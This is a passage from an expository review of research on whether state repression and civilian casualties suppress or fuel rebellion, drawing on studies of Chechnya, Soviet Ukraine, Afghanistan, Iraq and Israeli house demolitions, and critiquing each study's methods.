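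Even if the models are right, extreme violence does not reduce attacks below the level they predict after a month with no government violence. The comparison is not quite fair, since a month without operations was probably one with few rebels to fight. Still, the models show only that extreme violence leads to fewer attacks than moderate violence does.

Reverse causation could also produce an upside-down U. If the army steps up its operations when it sees a rebel offensive coming, more operations will precede more attacks. If it operates most in the worst month, attacks will often fall afterwards because bursts subside on their own. Zhukov's weights correct only for differences recorded in his data.

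Lyall's results are hard to reconcile with this, because he found fewer attacks after individual artillery strikes in the same war, although the average district was far below the threshold. Shelling may affect rebels differently from other operations, or the rising part of Zhukov's curve may partly reflect an army responding to rebel activity. Lyall also follows villages for 90 days, while Zhukov looks only at the next month. Neither study would detect the delayed revenge that Souleimanov and Siroky describe.

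The data also mix different kinds of violence. Zhukov counts an arrest, an assassination, a sweep and an air strike as one operation each, however many people they harm, so a month with 200 operations might consist mostly of arrests of named suspects. His results are about the number of government operations, and they don't establish that indiscriminate violence in particular has a threshold.

The rising part of the curve does not show why attacks rise, either. Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) reviewed political science articles published from 2000 to 2023 and built a mathematical model of three explanations for backlash: anger, learning, and what they call logistical efficiency. These can operate together, and observing a backlash does not necessarily show which one caused it.

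### The same test in 71 other countries

Chechnya might be unusual because an exceptionally strong government faced isolated rebels there. Zhukov therefore repeated the test in 71 other countries, using four datasets of violent events. He counted government and opposition actions by province and month, this time including riots and protests as opposition actions. The table gives the share of countries with each shape of curve, first for the curved model and then for the break model. A country can appear in more than one dataset.

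| Dataset | Countries | Attacks rise, then fall | Attacks only rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Conflict Location and Event Data | 52 | 94% / 96% | 4% / 2% |
| UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset | 33 | 85% / 94% | 12% / 6% |
| Worldwide Atrocities Dataset | 24 | 60% / 65% | 5% / 5% |
| Social Conflict Analysis Database | 35 | 71% / 80% | 9% / 3% |

Most countries in each dataset show the predicted shape, so the Chechen result is unlikely to be specific to that war. About a third of the countries in the atrocities data show neither pattern.

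This is weaker evidence than the high percentages suggest. Zhukov says these models adjust less rigorously for differences between places than the Chechen ones do. The atrocities data include countries with as few as three different levels of government violence, which is very little information for fitting a curve. The break model also searches each country's data for the best place to put a break, so it can find one in random variation. If attacks tend to subside by themselves after the worst months, the curve would bend downward in almost every country.

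### Why some governments need less violence

Zhukov expects the threshold to be lower for governments with better information. In the bullet example, a government that hit a rebel supporter with every second shot would need 60 shots instead of 120. To test this, he compares the roughly one-tenth of states that had the most secret police agencies when their conflict began with the rest.

States with many agencies reached the threshold with less violence. In the curved model, their median threshold was 5.7 standard deviations above the country's average monthly level of repression, compared with 11.5 for other states. A standard deviation measures how much a country's figures normally vary. In the break model, the thresholds were 1.3 standard deviations above average for states with many agencies and 3.9 for the others. Most of these levels are far above what a government normally does, which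 supports Zhukov's view that few governments ever reach the threshold.

The difference in threshold between states with many agencies and other states depends on the scale. When Zhukov expresses the threshold as a share of the most violent month recorded in a province, the curved model's estimates are nearly the same, at 49% for states with many agencies and 51% for the others. The break model's estimates still differ, at 16% and 24% respectively.

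Zhukov also reports how often repression only increased resistance, without reaching a threshold. In the break model, this happened in 9% of the states with many agencies and 33% of the rest. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 2% to 6% he reports for individual datasets using the same model, so they deserve little weight.

The link between secret police and lower thresholds may partly reflect dictatorship in general, since thresholds also tended to be lower where governments restricted political discussion. Zhukov argues that the bias should run the other way, because governments create such agencies when they face dangerous opponents, who should raise the threshold. That is plausible, but a strong state may also have both many agencies and weak rebels.

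Evidence that extreme repression can end a rebellion does not justify using it. In the bullet example, 90 of the government's 120 shots may hit people who were helping neither side, and in the theory their deaths are a by-product of winning. Zhukov writes that such research is not meant to advise dictators, who "do not need such advice".

Zhukov also argues that a government that wins through extreme violence has to keep the means of repression in place. Chechnya rebelled again in the 1990s, after two centuries of Russian and Soviet attempts at control that included forcible disarmament and even mass deportation. Among governments that survived a civil war, more than 75% of those that created new secret police agencies were still in power 50 years later, compared with 47% of those that did not, though the governments that created agencies may already have been stronger. If Zhukov is right,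 people who submit to extreme violence should resist again once the threat weakens.

### After the famine in Ukraine

Researchers can test this in Ukraine because the threat from Moscow rose and fell several times after a single act of mass repression. In the early 1930s the Soviet government forced peasants onto collective farms and demanded fixed quotas of grain. When the harvest fell by about a third, officials treated the shortage as sabotage. Agents went from house to house confiscating food, and villages that missed their quotas lost the right to buy any. Internal passports kept people from leaving to look for food. More than three million people starved between 1932 and 1934, about a tenth of the population.

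Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended the deaths. The punishment counts as indiscriminate violence either way, because officials picked out communities that had missed their quotas and punished everyone in them.

*Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov 2019) compares 386 districts over the following eight decades. It uses bad weather in 1931 and 1932 as an instrumental variable, because bad weather made farms more likely to miss their quotas and so increased deaths. The table shows the estimated effect of doubling a district's famine death rate, in standard deviations of each outcome, alongside the ordinary regression estimates.

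| Outcome | Soviet or Russian threat | Ordinary regression | With the weather instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to pro-Soviet partisans, 1941–1944 | Mostly weak | +0.35 | +0.77 |
| Votes against Soviet candidates, 1946–1958 | Strong | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Anti-Soviet protests, 1987–1991 | Mostly weak | +0.07 | +0.45 |
| Votes against pro-Russian parties, 2002–2014 | Weak | +0.19 | +0.36 |
| Protests against a pro-Russian president, 2009–2013 | Weak | +0.05 | +0.50 |

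People in districts that had suffered more in the famine opposed Moscow more when it could not easily punish them and less when it could. In Soviet elections the ballot had one candidate, officials rarely enforced secrecy, and a vote against the candidate could mark a person as disloyal. The low number of such votes is therefore evidence of compliance but little evidence of support. The greater opposition when Moscow could not easily punish people suggests that the famine had reduced its support all along.

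The two protest results depend entirely on the weather instrument, since the estimates without it are close to zero. The instrument is only moderately strong, with F-statistics between about 12 and 13.5. It would also be misleading if bad weather affected later politics other than through the famine. Rozenas and Zhukov checked this in western Ukraine, which had a similar climate but joined the Soviet Union only in 1939 and escaped the famine. There, the weather of 1931 and 1932 did not predict later politics in the same way.

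Comparing votes with protests and partisan camps is risky because they reflect very different behavior. The wartime results avoid this problem by using the same measure each year. Rozenas and Zhukov count the base camps of the partisans, who fought the German occupiers on Moscow's behalf, and treat fewer camps in an area as a sign of more opposition to them. In 1941 opposition was strongest in the districts that the famine had hit hardest. The difference shrank until 1943, when Soviet victories at Stalingrad and Kursk made it likely that the secret police would return. By 1944 the partisans met less opposition in these districts than elsewhere. Partisans may also have moved their camps for military reasons as the front approached, so the number of camps doesn't reflect only what villagers wanted.

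In the last years of the Soviet Union, the effect on protest also changed with how the government treated opposition. It became clear after spring 1989, when the authorities allowed a Ukrainian opposition movement to form. It peaked the following winter, as the share of Soviet protests that ended in arrests fell from 14% in August 1989 to 2% in January 1990. The effect weakened when arrests rose again in late 1990.

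Rozenas and Zhukov examined the records of more than a million Red Army soldiers born in Soviet Ukraine. Soldiers from districts hit hard by the famine were more likely to desert, defect, be captured or go missing, and less likely to be killed or wounded. Both results are only marginally significant, but they suggest that the famine itself turned people against Moscow during the war, rather than German propaganda about it, which most of these soldiers would not have seen.

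The main weakness of the study is that Moscow's threat changed for all of Ukraine at once. The 386 districts provide good evidence about the famine, but the threat changed only a handful of times, and much else changed at the same times. Rozenas and Zhukov concede that one could explain each result separately, but argue that the threat is the simplest explanation of all of them together.

There is also some evidence from places that faced different threats at the same time. In 2017, interviewers surveyed 1,246 people in the eastern Ukrainian provinces of Kharkiv, Donetsk and Luhansk. Pro-Russian separatists had seized territory in Donetsk and Luhansk. In towns that the separatists had never held, people whose relatives had died in the famine opposed pro-Russian armed groups more than other residents did, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. In towns that the separatists had held for 90 days,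 the difference was about zero. Fear of the separatists' return could explain this, as could the departure of their strongest opponents or a reluctance to speak frankly to interviewers.

### Deportation and later votes

In western Ukraine, Soviet forces fought nationalist rebels from 1943 into the 1950s and deported more than 250,000 people, mainly to Siberia. Deportation orders formally covered only the families of suspected rebels and of people whose absence nobody could explain, but the secret police sometimes deported whole villages, or took another family if they could not find the one on their list.

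The deportations seem to have worked in the short run. Zhukov found in earlier research that rebel attacks in the average district fell by 38.9% immediately after deportations but rose by 7% after conventional operations. Some of that drop probably came from removing the people who fed and sheltered the rebels, so it does not mean that those who stayed became more willing to obey.

Rozenas, Schutte and Zhukov (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Violence*, examine how the same districts voted in independent Ukraine between 2004 and 2014. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Soviets deported more people from nationalist strongholds, which might have voted against pro-Russian parties anyway. Rozenas and colleagues address this problem in two ways.

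They first use distance to the railway as an instrument, because deportation was easier near a railway and the network was decades older than the conflict. In the 2012 parliamentary election, a one-standard-deviation increase in deportations reduced the margin for pro-Russian parties by 0.34 standard deviations, or about 6 percentage points. The estimated effect is negative in all seven elections, but in the presidential elections of 2004 and 2014 it is too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. The instrument is also weak, with a test statistic below 10 in six of the seven elections.

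The second method is a cutoff design in which Rozenas and colleagues compare polling stations within 10 km of borders between districts with very different numbers of deportations. Local party and police chiefs decided whom to deport, and some were much more zealous than others. The Soviets had drawn the borders only a few years earlier, so neighbouring settlements on either side should have been similar beforehand. Rozenas and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in deportations reduced support for pro-Russian parties by 0.17 to 0.19 standard deviations. Zealous chiefs may also have seized more property or treated people worse in other ways, so deportation may not explain the whole effect.

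Both methods give much larger effects than an ordinary regression, which estimates the loss at 0.06 standard deviations. Rozenas and colleagues argue that the ordinary regression understates the effect. But in the 2023 re-analysis of political science papers, a wide gap combined with a weak instrument was the warning sign. The deportations probably cost Moscow support in these communities, though perhaps less than the headline estimates.

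Soviet rule in western Ukraine lasted until 1991, more than three decades after the fighting ended. A government that wanted only obedience may have seen the campaign as a success throughout that time. The loss of support showed in elections only once people could vote without fear of Moscow.

### When the threat has not gone away

In China, the same party has stayed in power since the violence. Wang's *The Political Legacy of Violence During China's Cultural Revolution* finds that people who grew up in places with more state-sponsored violence in the late 1960s trust national political leaders less, but that the violence also had a lasting coercive effect on their behaviour. This fits the famine study's claim that repression can obtain compliance while destroying support.

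People may also withdraw from politics instead of complying or resisting. *Stalin's terror and the long-term political effects of mass repression* reports that communities the Soviet state had repressed more heavily had lower turnout in Russia between 2003 and 2012, with a similar pattern in Ukraine between 2004 and 2014. A continuing threat does not easily explain the low turnout in Ukraine, where people could vote without much fear. *Political Effects of State-Led Repression* (Bautista 2025) found that people who had suffered repression in Chile moved left or right no more than a matched comparison group.

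Hostility toward the perpetrator seems to be the more common legacy. *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló 2025) combined the original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. People exposed to wartime violence were consistently more hostile to their former enemies and more attached to their own side, and the time since the conflict made little difference. The results do not separate indiscriminate from selective violence.

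Recent evidence from Russia is harder to reconcile with the idea that a continuing threat keeps people quiet. In *Roots of Courage*, Tkachenko, Zakharov and Saimassay (2026) compared the locations of the administrative centres of the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced labour camps, with more than 19,500 detentions of people who protested against the invasion of Ukraine between 2022 and 2025. Municipalities closer to former camps had more detentions, even though the Russian state was punishing dissent, and surveys found more opposition to the war there. *The Repression-Dissent Nexus in High-Threat Environments* (2025) argues that in Romania, too, living near repressive institutions fosters norms of opposition to the regime.

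The Gulag findings may not show the effects of punishing a community. Most prisoners came from elsewhere, though some settled nearby after their release, so distance from a camp does not measure how much local people suffered. The effects are also concentrated among younger Russians, who never lived under Stalin. Tkachenko and colleagues think these Russians learned about his crimes at school after the Soviet collapse, and that camp remains and memorials kept people aware of them. People who learn about repression this way may see it as unjust without acquiring the fear that kept the famine districts obedient.

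## Whom civilians blame for harm

The research on Vietnam, Chechnya and Ukraine mostly examines one perpetrator at a time. In many irregular wars both sides harm civilians, and civilians judge them differently. In Afghanistan in 2010, the Taliban killed an estimated 2,080 civilians, while the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force fighting alongside the Afghan government, killed 440. Yet when interviewers asked men in five mainly Pashtun provinces how often each side took care to avoid harming innocent people, the average answer was 1.92 for the Taliban and 0.56 for the foreign forces, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (always).

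In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011) designed a survey to test whether the effect of harm depends on who inflicts it. They argue that most theories of civil war leave this out by assuming that civilians care mainly about survival and react to harm the same way whoever causes it.

### Harm by one's own side

People tend to judge their own group more kindly than other groups, a tendency psychologists call intergroup bias. They blame circumstances when their own side behaves badly and character when outsiders do. Suppose a bomb the Taliban buried for a convoy kills a Pashtun shopkeeper. His Pashtun neighbours may say that the fighters, who are mostly Pashtun too, had no other way to stop the convoy. If soldiers in the convoy had shot him by mistake, the same neighbours might say that foreigners do not care whom they kill.

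Lyall and his co-authors therefore predicted that harm by ISAF would reduce support for ISAF and increase support for the Taliban, while harm by the Taliban would slightly reduce support for the Taliban without increasing support for ISAF.

Blame also depends on who people think brought the danger. According to ISAF's records, the Taliban caused 89% of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010. In the survey, however, 37% of the men said that foreign forces had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33% said that the Taliban had. Part of the gap arises because the survey counted property damage and ISAF did not. Lyall and colleagues suggest that some Afghans also blamed ISAF for Taliban bombs, since the bombs were there only because ISAF was. This need not be bias, because people can know that the Taliban planted a bomb and still hold ISAF responsible for bringing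 the war to their area.

### Asking about the Taliban indirectly

Between 18 January and 3 February 2011, interviewers questioned 2,754 men aged 16 or over in 204 villages. The researchers chose the five provinces at random from the 13 with a Pashtun majority, then chose districts and villages at random within them. About 89% of the men they tried to interview took part. The sample excluded large towns, and it excluded women because interviewing them in these areas was too difficult.

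Asking a villager whether he supports the Taliban could put both him and the interviewer in danger, so the researchers used an endorsement experiment. They asked each man his opinion of four reforms that both ISAF and the Taliban had publicly backed, to the prisons, the election commission, the choice of district councils and the anti-corruption office. A random third of the men heard each reform described as "a recent proposal", another third heard that the proposal was "by the Taliban", and the rest heard that it was "by foreign forces". Each man answered on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

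Suppose 60% of those who hear no name agree with the prison reform, 70% agree when the Taliban propose it, and 45% agree when foreign forces do. The three groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the Taliban's name must have raised agreement by 10 points and the foreigners' name lowered it by 15. Researchers can't tell from one man's answer whether he supports the Taliban, because they don't know what he would have said without the name.

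Before these questions, the interviewers asked each man directly whether he or his family had "suffered harm due to the actions of foreign forces" in the past year, and then asked the same about the Taliban. Only 1% to 2% declined to answer or did not know.

Men who reported harm by ISAF supported the Taliban much more than other men did, and supported ISAF much less. Men who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban slightly less, but supported ISAF no more than other men did. The researchers measure support in standard deviations of people's general support for reform. On that scale, the change in support for the Taliban associated with harm by ISAF was 0.42 higher than the change in support for ISAF associated with harm by the Taliban, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.81. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The final article, by Lyall, Blair and Imai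 (2013), reports the same asymmetry.

Differences among Pashtuns also fit the argument. In tribes that had largely sided with the Taliban, men whom the Taliban had harmed supported the Taliban more than other men in those tribes did. Harm by ISAF made little difference to Taliban support in those tribes, perhaps because support was already high. In the other tribes, harm by ISAF raised Taliban support by 0.61 standard deviations more than it did in the Taliban-aligned tribes (95% range 0.22 to 1.11).

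The experiment randomly assigned only the name attached to a proposal, not the harm. A man who already hated ISAF may have been more likely to say that ISAF had damaged his house, or to blame it for damage of unclear origin. The link between harm and support would then partly reflect the effect of support on reported harm. This is a serious worry because the researchers found no consistent relationship with support when they replaced the men's own reports with counts of attacks near each village, or with ISAF's records of civilian casualties. Lyall and colleagues think support depends on personal experience, which a count for a whole village misses, but reports biased by prior loyalty would produce the same pattern.

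A different kind of experiment avoids this problem by letting researchers control who did the harm, although only in a written story. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro 2016) cites other work by Lyall and his colleagues, in which changing the ethnicity in a story about wartime harm changed how much respondents approved of informing.

### Can answers given in a war zone be trusted?

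The interviewers' firm had to negotiate access to the Afghan villages with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. On average, three other people were present at each interview. Under those conditions, answers to a direct question about the Taliban would probably have reflected fear as much as opinion.

The indirect questions reduce that problem but don't remove it. If a villager thinks it unwise to criticise a Taliban proposal in front of his neighbours, he will agree with it, and the experiment will record his caution as support. Only about 4.5% of respondents overall answered "don't know" to the reform questions, but many refused to answer in Now Zad, a district of Helmand where ISAF was fighting the Taliban at the time, which suggests that some men felt exposed.

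Respondents' caution could also explain part of the asymmetry. If the Taliban were more likely than ISAF to punish the wrong answer, men whom they had harmed would have had good reason to hide their anger. But those same men told a stranger that the Taliban had harmed them, which was surely the riskier thing to say.

Polls from Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, or from Gaza under Israeli bombardment, need similar scrutiny. Respondents may fear the army that controls or attacks the area, the authorities on their own side, or whoever is listening. The sample also excludes the dead and most of those who have fled, who may be the people the violence affected most. To interpret a change in approval of Hamas during a bombardment, readers need to know whether pollsters interviewed people in a tent with other families present, and whether the same kinds of people were still there to ask. The same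 applies to surveys about the Russian or Ukrainian government in a town that has changed hands.

### Payments and apologies

The Afghan survey also asked whether the side that caused the harm had afterwards "approached" the family, which respondents understood as a polite way of asking about compensation. ISAF usually made a single payment of about $2,500, which also freed it from criminal liability. The Taliban gave a funeral speech praising the dead, then provided small monthly payments or supplies such as kerosene and food.

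Compared with men whom ISAF had harmed and then ignored, men it had harmed and then approached were 0.91 standard deviations less favourable to the Taliban relative to ISAF (95% range 0.46 to 1.40), almost enough to cancel the effect of the harm. The Taliban's corresponding gain from approaching people was 0.57 (0.19 to 0.95).

Either figure could overstate what an apology achieves. ISAF approached only 16% of the people who said it had harmed them, and units were less likely to go back with money where they expected armed resistance, so the families who got payments probably already lived in friendlier villages. The Taliban approached more than 60% of those they had harmed, so this selection affects their figure less. The data also cannot show whether the money or the visit mattered more.

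Warnings might work similarly, by persuading people that an army had tried to spare them. They are unlikely to have this effect if nobody can act on them, as with the leaflets that American aircraft scattered over South Vietnam.

### Blaming one side without helping the other

Civilians who turn against one side do not necessarily support the other. In the Afghan survey, which measured support for ISAF and the Taliban separately, harm by the Taliban slightly reduced men's support for the Taliban but did not increase their support for ISAF.

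A single score for which side people prefer would not distinguish a village that rejects both sides from one that is content with either. Support for the two sides was almost equal in 17 of the 204 villages, and the score would not show which of these was true there. A poll that asks Gazans only about Hamas has the same problem, because a fall in approval of Hamas would not show whether people had become more willing to do what Israel demands.

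Shaver and Shapiro counted one kind of help that civilians give an army, information about insurgents. Coalition forces (the Americans and their allies in Iraq) and the Iraqi government ran telephone lines where people could report insurgents anonymously. Insurgents feared the lines enough to vandalise the billboards advertising them and tie up the operators with threats and prank calls. The lines received more than 5,000 calls a day, about three quarters of which were harassment or death threats.

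Shaver and Shapiro therefore counted only the tips that officials judged useful. They used declassified charts to get weekly numbers for 13 of Iraq's 18 provinces over about 60 weeks from June 2007. The median was 24 tips a week per province. They combined these numbers with records of civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, an organisation that compiles press reports. They used deaths that occurred during fighting, most of which are collateral damage under Kalyvas's definitions, and excluded deliberate killings of civilians.

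For each province, they compared the change in deaths from one week to the next with the change in tips a week later. They argue that these short-term changes in deaths are largely due to chance, since the same firefight may kill a passer-by or nobody. They also adjusted for whatever affected the whole country in a given week.

Each additional civilian the Coalition killed reduced useful tips the next week by about 0.8, while each one insurgents killed increased them by about 0.5. In weeks when insurgents killed civilians, they typically killed four, which implies two more tips, or about 8% of the median week's total. Two more tips could matter a great deal, because a single tip sometimes led soldiers to a bomb workshop or an insurgent leader.

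The estimates changed little when Shaver and Shapiro dropped any one province. They also checked whether one week's tips were related to the next week's deaths, which would suggest that something else was driving both, and found no relationship. The study's main weakness is the size of the provinces it compares. The median province had about a million inhabitants, many of whom lived far from any given killing, and chance differences between firefights tend to average out over an area that large. With smaller areas, comparing weeks with more and fewer deaths would come closer to an experiment.

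The drop in tips after a Coalition killing was about 60% larger than the rise after an insurgent one. This resembles the Afghan asymmetry, but in the main model the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16), and group loyalty is not needed to explain it. An Iraqi angry with the Coalition only had to stay silent, as most people did anyway, while one angry with the insurgents had to phone in a tip. If fighters at a checkpoint found the call on his phone, they would almost certainly torture and kill him. Even if people blamed both sides equally, tips could have risen less after insurgent killings than they fell after Coalition ones.

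People may also have stayed indoors after any killing and so seen less to report. Shaver and Shapiro reject this as the main explanation, because tips rose after insurgents killed civilians. It could still account for the difference in size. If blame moved tips by 0.65 in either direction and staying at home removed 0.15 in both cases, the result would be

−0.65 − 0.15 = −0.8 after a Coalition killing, and

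+0.65 − 0.15 = +0.5 after an insurgent killing,

which are the estimates they found. The Iraqi data therefore show that civilians penalised both sides, but not that they blamed the Coalition more.

### Civilian deaths and later attacks in Iraq

If Iraqis give the Coalition less information after it kills civilians, insurgents should find it easier to attack. Condra and Shapiro tested this in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) with weekly records from all 104 Iraqi districts between February 2004 and February 2009. The records covered about 169,000 insurgent attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government targets and nearly 20,000 incidents in which civilians died.

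Like the study of tips, theirs relies on chance variation in who gets hit. The number of attacks in a district was strongly correlated from one week to the next (0.95), but the number of civilians the Coalition killed was almost uncorrelated (0.04). They ran a regression on weekly changes, and also used matching to compare weeks in districts with similar levels and trends of attacks over the previous five weeks.

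The table gives the estimated change in the following week's attacks, per 100,000 residents, for each additional civilian killed. An asterisk marks estimates that could easily be zero.

| Districts and method | Killed by the Coalition | Killed by insurgents |
|---|---|---|
| All, regression | +0.003 | −0.017 |
| All, matching | +0.16 | −0.019* |
| Ethnically mixed, regression | +0.003 | −0.018 |
| Sunni, regression | +0.027* | −0.032* |
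| Sunni, matching | +0.38 | −0.023* |

Both the regression and the matching estimates suggest that insurgent attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them, but the two methods disagree widely about the size of these effects. In the regression, a civilian death caused by insurgents had about six times the effect of one caused by the Coalition. In the matching analysis, a death caused by the Coalition had about eight times the effect of one caused by insurgents. The estimates for insurgents are similar, but the estimate for the Coalition is some 60 times larger under matching. A typical Coalition incident, with two deaths, would lead to 0.9 extra attacks in an average district by the matching estimate and about 0.015 by the regression. Condra and Shapiro warn that the methods use different samples, but they do not settle which to believe.

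For a typical insurgent incident, with 3.7 deaths, the matching estimate implies about 0.4 fewer attacks in a mixed district of median size. (The article gives 3.6, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point.)

Another weakness of the Coalition result is that one of Condra and Shapiro's tests gave some evidence that Coalition killings were related to attacks that were already coming, perhaps because soldiers who expected trouble were quicker to shoot. When they dropped 693 unusual district-weeks, this evidence weakened and the estimate did not shrink.

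The results for Sunni districts, where the insurgency had most support, are closest to the Afghan findings. By the matching method, attacks there rose more than twice as much after a Coalition killing as they did nationwide, and did not clearly fall after an insurgent killing. In mixed districts, the article's regression estimates show a response against both sides, although according to its abstract there was none against the Coalition. Condra and Shapiro suggest that mixed areas contained more people whose loyalty could still shift, and that insurgents found it harder to control informers among neighbours of another sect.

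### Anger, resolve or information

Attacks might rise after an army kills civilians because angry people demand revenge or join the rebels. Alternatively, the rebels may need to show that the army has not beaten them, whatever civilians feel. Condra and Shapiro favour a third explanation, that civilians stop giving the army information.

Condra and Shapiro give several reasons to doubt that a demand for revenge caused the rise in attacks after Coalition killings. Insurgents could respond to such a demand only if they had been attacking less than they could, which Condra and Shapiro think unlikely in general. The effects were also concentrated in the more urban half of the districts, where more people can see what insurgents do and an informer is harder to identify. Finally, shootings and roadside bombings, which a tip can foil, increased after Coalition killings, while mortar and rocket attacks,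 which are harder to stop that way, became less frequent.

Shaver and Shapiro's later finding that tips did fall is good support for this account. It does not rule out the others, since anger is also a reason to stop informing. Condra and Shapiro themselves list revenge among the reasons for withholding information.

A need to show resolve is harder to rule out as the reason rebels in Iraq attacked more after Coalition killings. The Coalition may have killed more civilians in weeks when it fought harder, and rebels may answer a heavy operation to prove to local people that they are still a force. Condra and Shapiro cannot fully adjust for this because their records leave out Coalition raids and strikes that drew no return fire. The best test would compare strikes that killed civilians with similar strikes that killed nobody. If attacks rose equally after both, civilians' anger could not be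 the cause. But rebels also seem to have attacked less after killing civilians by accident, and a need to show resolve does not explain this, since fighters who want to look strong have no obvious reason to reduce their attacks.

In Iraq, the rise in attacks after Coalition forces killed civilians lasted two to five weeks, and the fall after insurgents killed civilians lasted one. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) found no immediate rise in attacks in Afghanistan but a slower one, confined to the area where the civilians had died. They think this points to recruitment, which takes time. They found no similar slow reaction in Iraq. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, Shapiro told an audience in Washington that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties would mean one fewer attack in an average Afghan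 district over the next six weeks.

The same act may have reduced the information foreign forces received in Iraq and brought the rebels recruits in Afghanistan. Condra and Shapiro explain the difference by what each insurgency lacked. Iraqi rebels had enough fighters but had to hide from a far stronger army in crowded cities. The Afghan war was more rural, and the rebels there seem to have been short of men. Where rebels are short of men, a drop in tips to their enemy would matter less, and anger that brings in recruits would matter more.

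### Who controls the news

Civilians can blame an armed actor only for harm they know about. About 70% of the Afghan respondents had heard of foreign forces harming someone in their area in the past year, and fewer than 40% had heard of the Taliban doing so. Since the Taliban killed many more civilians, news of their violence may have spread less widely, or people may have been more willing to blame foreign forces when it was unclear who was responsible.

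In *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, Condra and Shapiro (2014) recommend that governments publicise the harm insurgents do. They say that in later work, just telling people that their country suffered more violence than its neighbours could reduce support for violent organisations.

Publicity probably matters less than experience, however. In the Afghan survey, men who had only heard of harm by ISAF in their area reacted in the same direction as those who had suffered it, apparently less strongly, though the difference could be due to chance. Condra, Felter and their colleagues found that civilian deaths elsewhere in Afghanistan did not lead to more attacks locally, and concluded that propaganda was not behind the rise in attacks. News of a distant killing may change people's opinion of an armed actor long before they are willing to act on that opinion.

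## What selective punishment achieves and what it requires

Civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq reacted differently to harm depending on who had caused it. Their reaction may also depend on why the perpetrator chose its victims. Most researchers on civil war expect an army that punishes only the people who resist to win obedience that an army shelling whole villages cannot. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, summarise the usual reasons: people regard punishment of the guilty as fairer, and it gives those who stay out of the fighting no reason to join it.

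In the worked example of a villager's risks, switching from indiscriminate to selective violence moved the risk difference from −10 to +4 percentage points, so that complying became safer than joining the rebels. To achieve this, a perpetrator needs four things:

- It has to know which individuals resisted, which usually means that someone has to tell it.
- It has to be able to reach those people, although they may be armed, warned or in hiding.
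- The victims' families and neighbours have to see that the perpetrator chose them for something they did.
- Everyone has to believe that people who comply will be spared, which is what assurance means.

### Why people doubt that obedience will save them

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why threats need assurance in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A gunman who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot a man who stops. If the man expects to be shot either way, he may as well run. Schelling had noticed something similar with his children, who defied him if they saw that he was already angry.

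The political scientist Reid Pauly (2024) argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* that even severe and believable threats fail when the target does not believe the accompanying promise to spare those who comply. He attributes this to an assurance dilemma, in which whatever makes a threat more believable tends to make the promise less so, because a perpetrator strong enough to punish anyone can also punish people who have given in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro make a related argument in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tracing belief in assurances to the coercer's power and reputation for restraint.

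*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's 2025 book, gives three reasons why targets expect punishment even if they concede. A coercer may make several demands and keep punishing the target for those it has not met. Several coercers may act independently, so satisfying one does not stop the others. Conceding may reveal past misconduct and lead to more punishment.

Pauly studies governments under pressure to give up nuclear weapons, but a villager could also doubt that complying will keep him safe. An army may spare a man whom an allied militia then shoots. A rebel who surrenders has to admit that he was a rebel, and he could be punished for it.

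One of Pauly's cases is Iraq, which destroyed its banned weapons programmes after the Gulf War and let inspectors in, though it never disclosed everything. Its leaders gradually concluded that the sanctions would continue whatever they did. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iran fits Pauly's argument less neatly, because it cut back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that Iran only partly complied, since it moved some of the work underground. His argument rests on four countries and his reading of what their leaders believed, so it shows that a threat can fail when its targets doubt that complying will spare them, but not how often this happens.

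The risk model shows how much trust a perpetrator needs. Let *q* be the chance, in the villager's own estimate, that the perpetrator will keep its promise to spare him. If it breaks the promise, it treats him like someone who resisted without protection. His danger from the perpetrator after complying is then q × a + (1 − q) × b instead of *a*, and complying is safer than joining the rebels only if

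q > (p × b + r) ÷ (b − a).

In the selective case of the worked example (*a* = 1%, *b* = 20%, *p* = 50% and *r* = 5%), the villager has to be at least 79% sure that the promise will hold. If the perpetrator doubles the danger of resisting to 40%, the required certainty falls to 64%. It can never fall below *p*, the share of the danger that the rebels' protection removes, so in this example no threat is harsh enough to persuade a villager who thinks the promise has only a 50% chance of holding.

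Harsher threats also help the perpetrator only if they leave the villager's trust intact. Suppose that doubling the danger of resistance cuts his trust from 80% to 60%. Before the escalation, complying was marginally safer than joining the rebels. Now complying carries a risk of about 22% and joining carries 20%, so the harsher threat has pushed him toward the rebels.

### Demolished houses in the West Bank and Gaza

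The Israeli army destroyed Palestinian houses for two reasons during the second intifada, the uprising that began in September 2000. In punitive demolitions, it destroyed or sealed the homes of people it had linked to attacks on Israelis. In precautionary demolitions, it cleared houses because of where they stood, for example near the Egyptian border or overlooking a road that Israeli settlers used, without claiming that the residents had done anything.

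Benmelech and colleagues compared the effects of the two practices on suicide attacks. They had records of 150 people who carried out or attempted such attacks between late 2000 and the end of 2005, including where each lived. For each of 16 districts, they related the number of attackers from the district each month to the number of houses the army had demolished there the month before. They controlled for lasting differences between districts and for anything that affected all districts in a given year.

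| | Punitive | Precautionary |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | October 2000 to December 2005 | 2004 and 2005 |
| Houses demolished | 628 | 1,172 |
| One standard deviation, in houses per district and month | 2.04 | 7.99 |
| Effect of that increase on attackers from the district the next month | −11.7% | +48.7% (without Rafah) |
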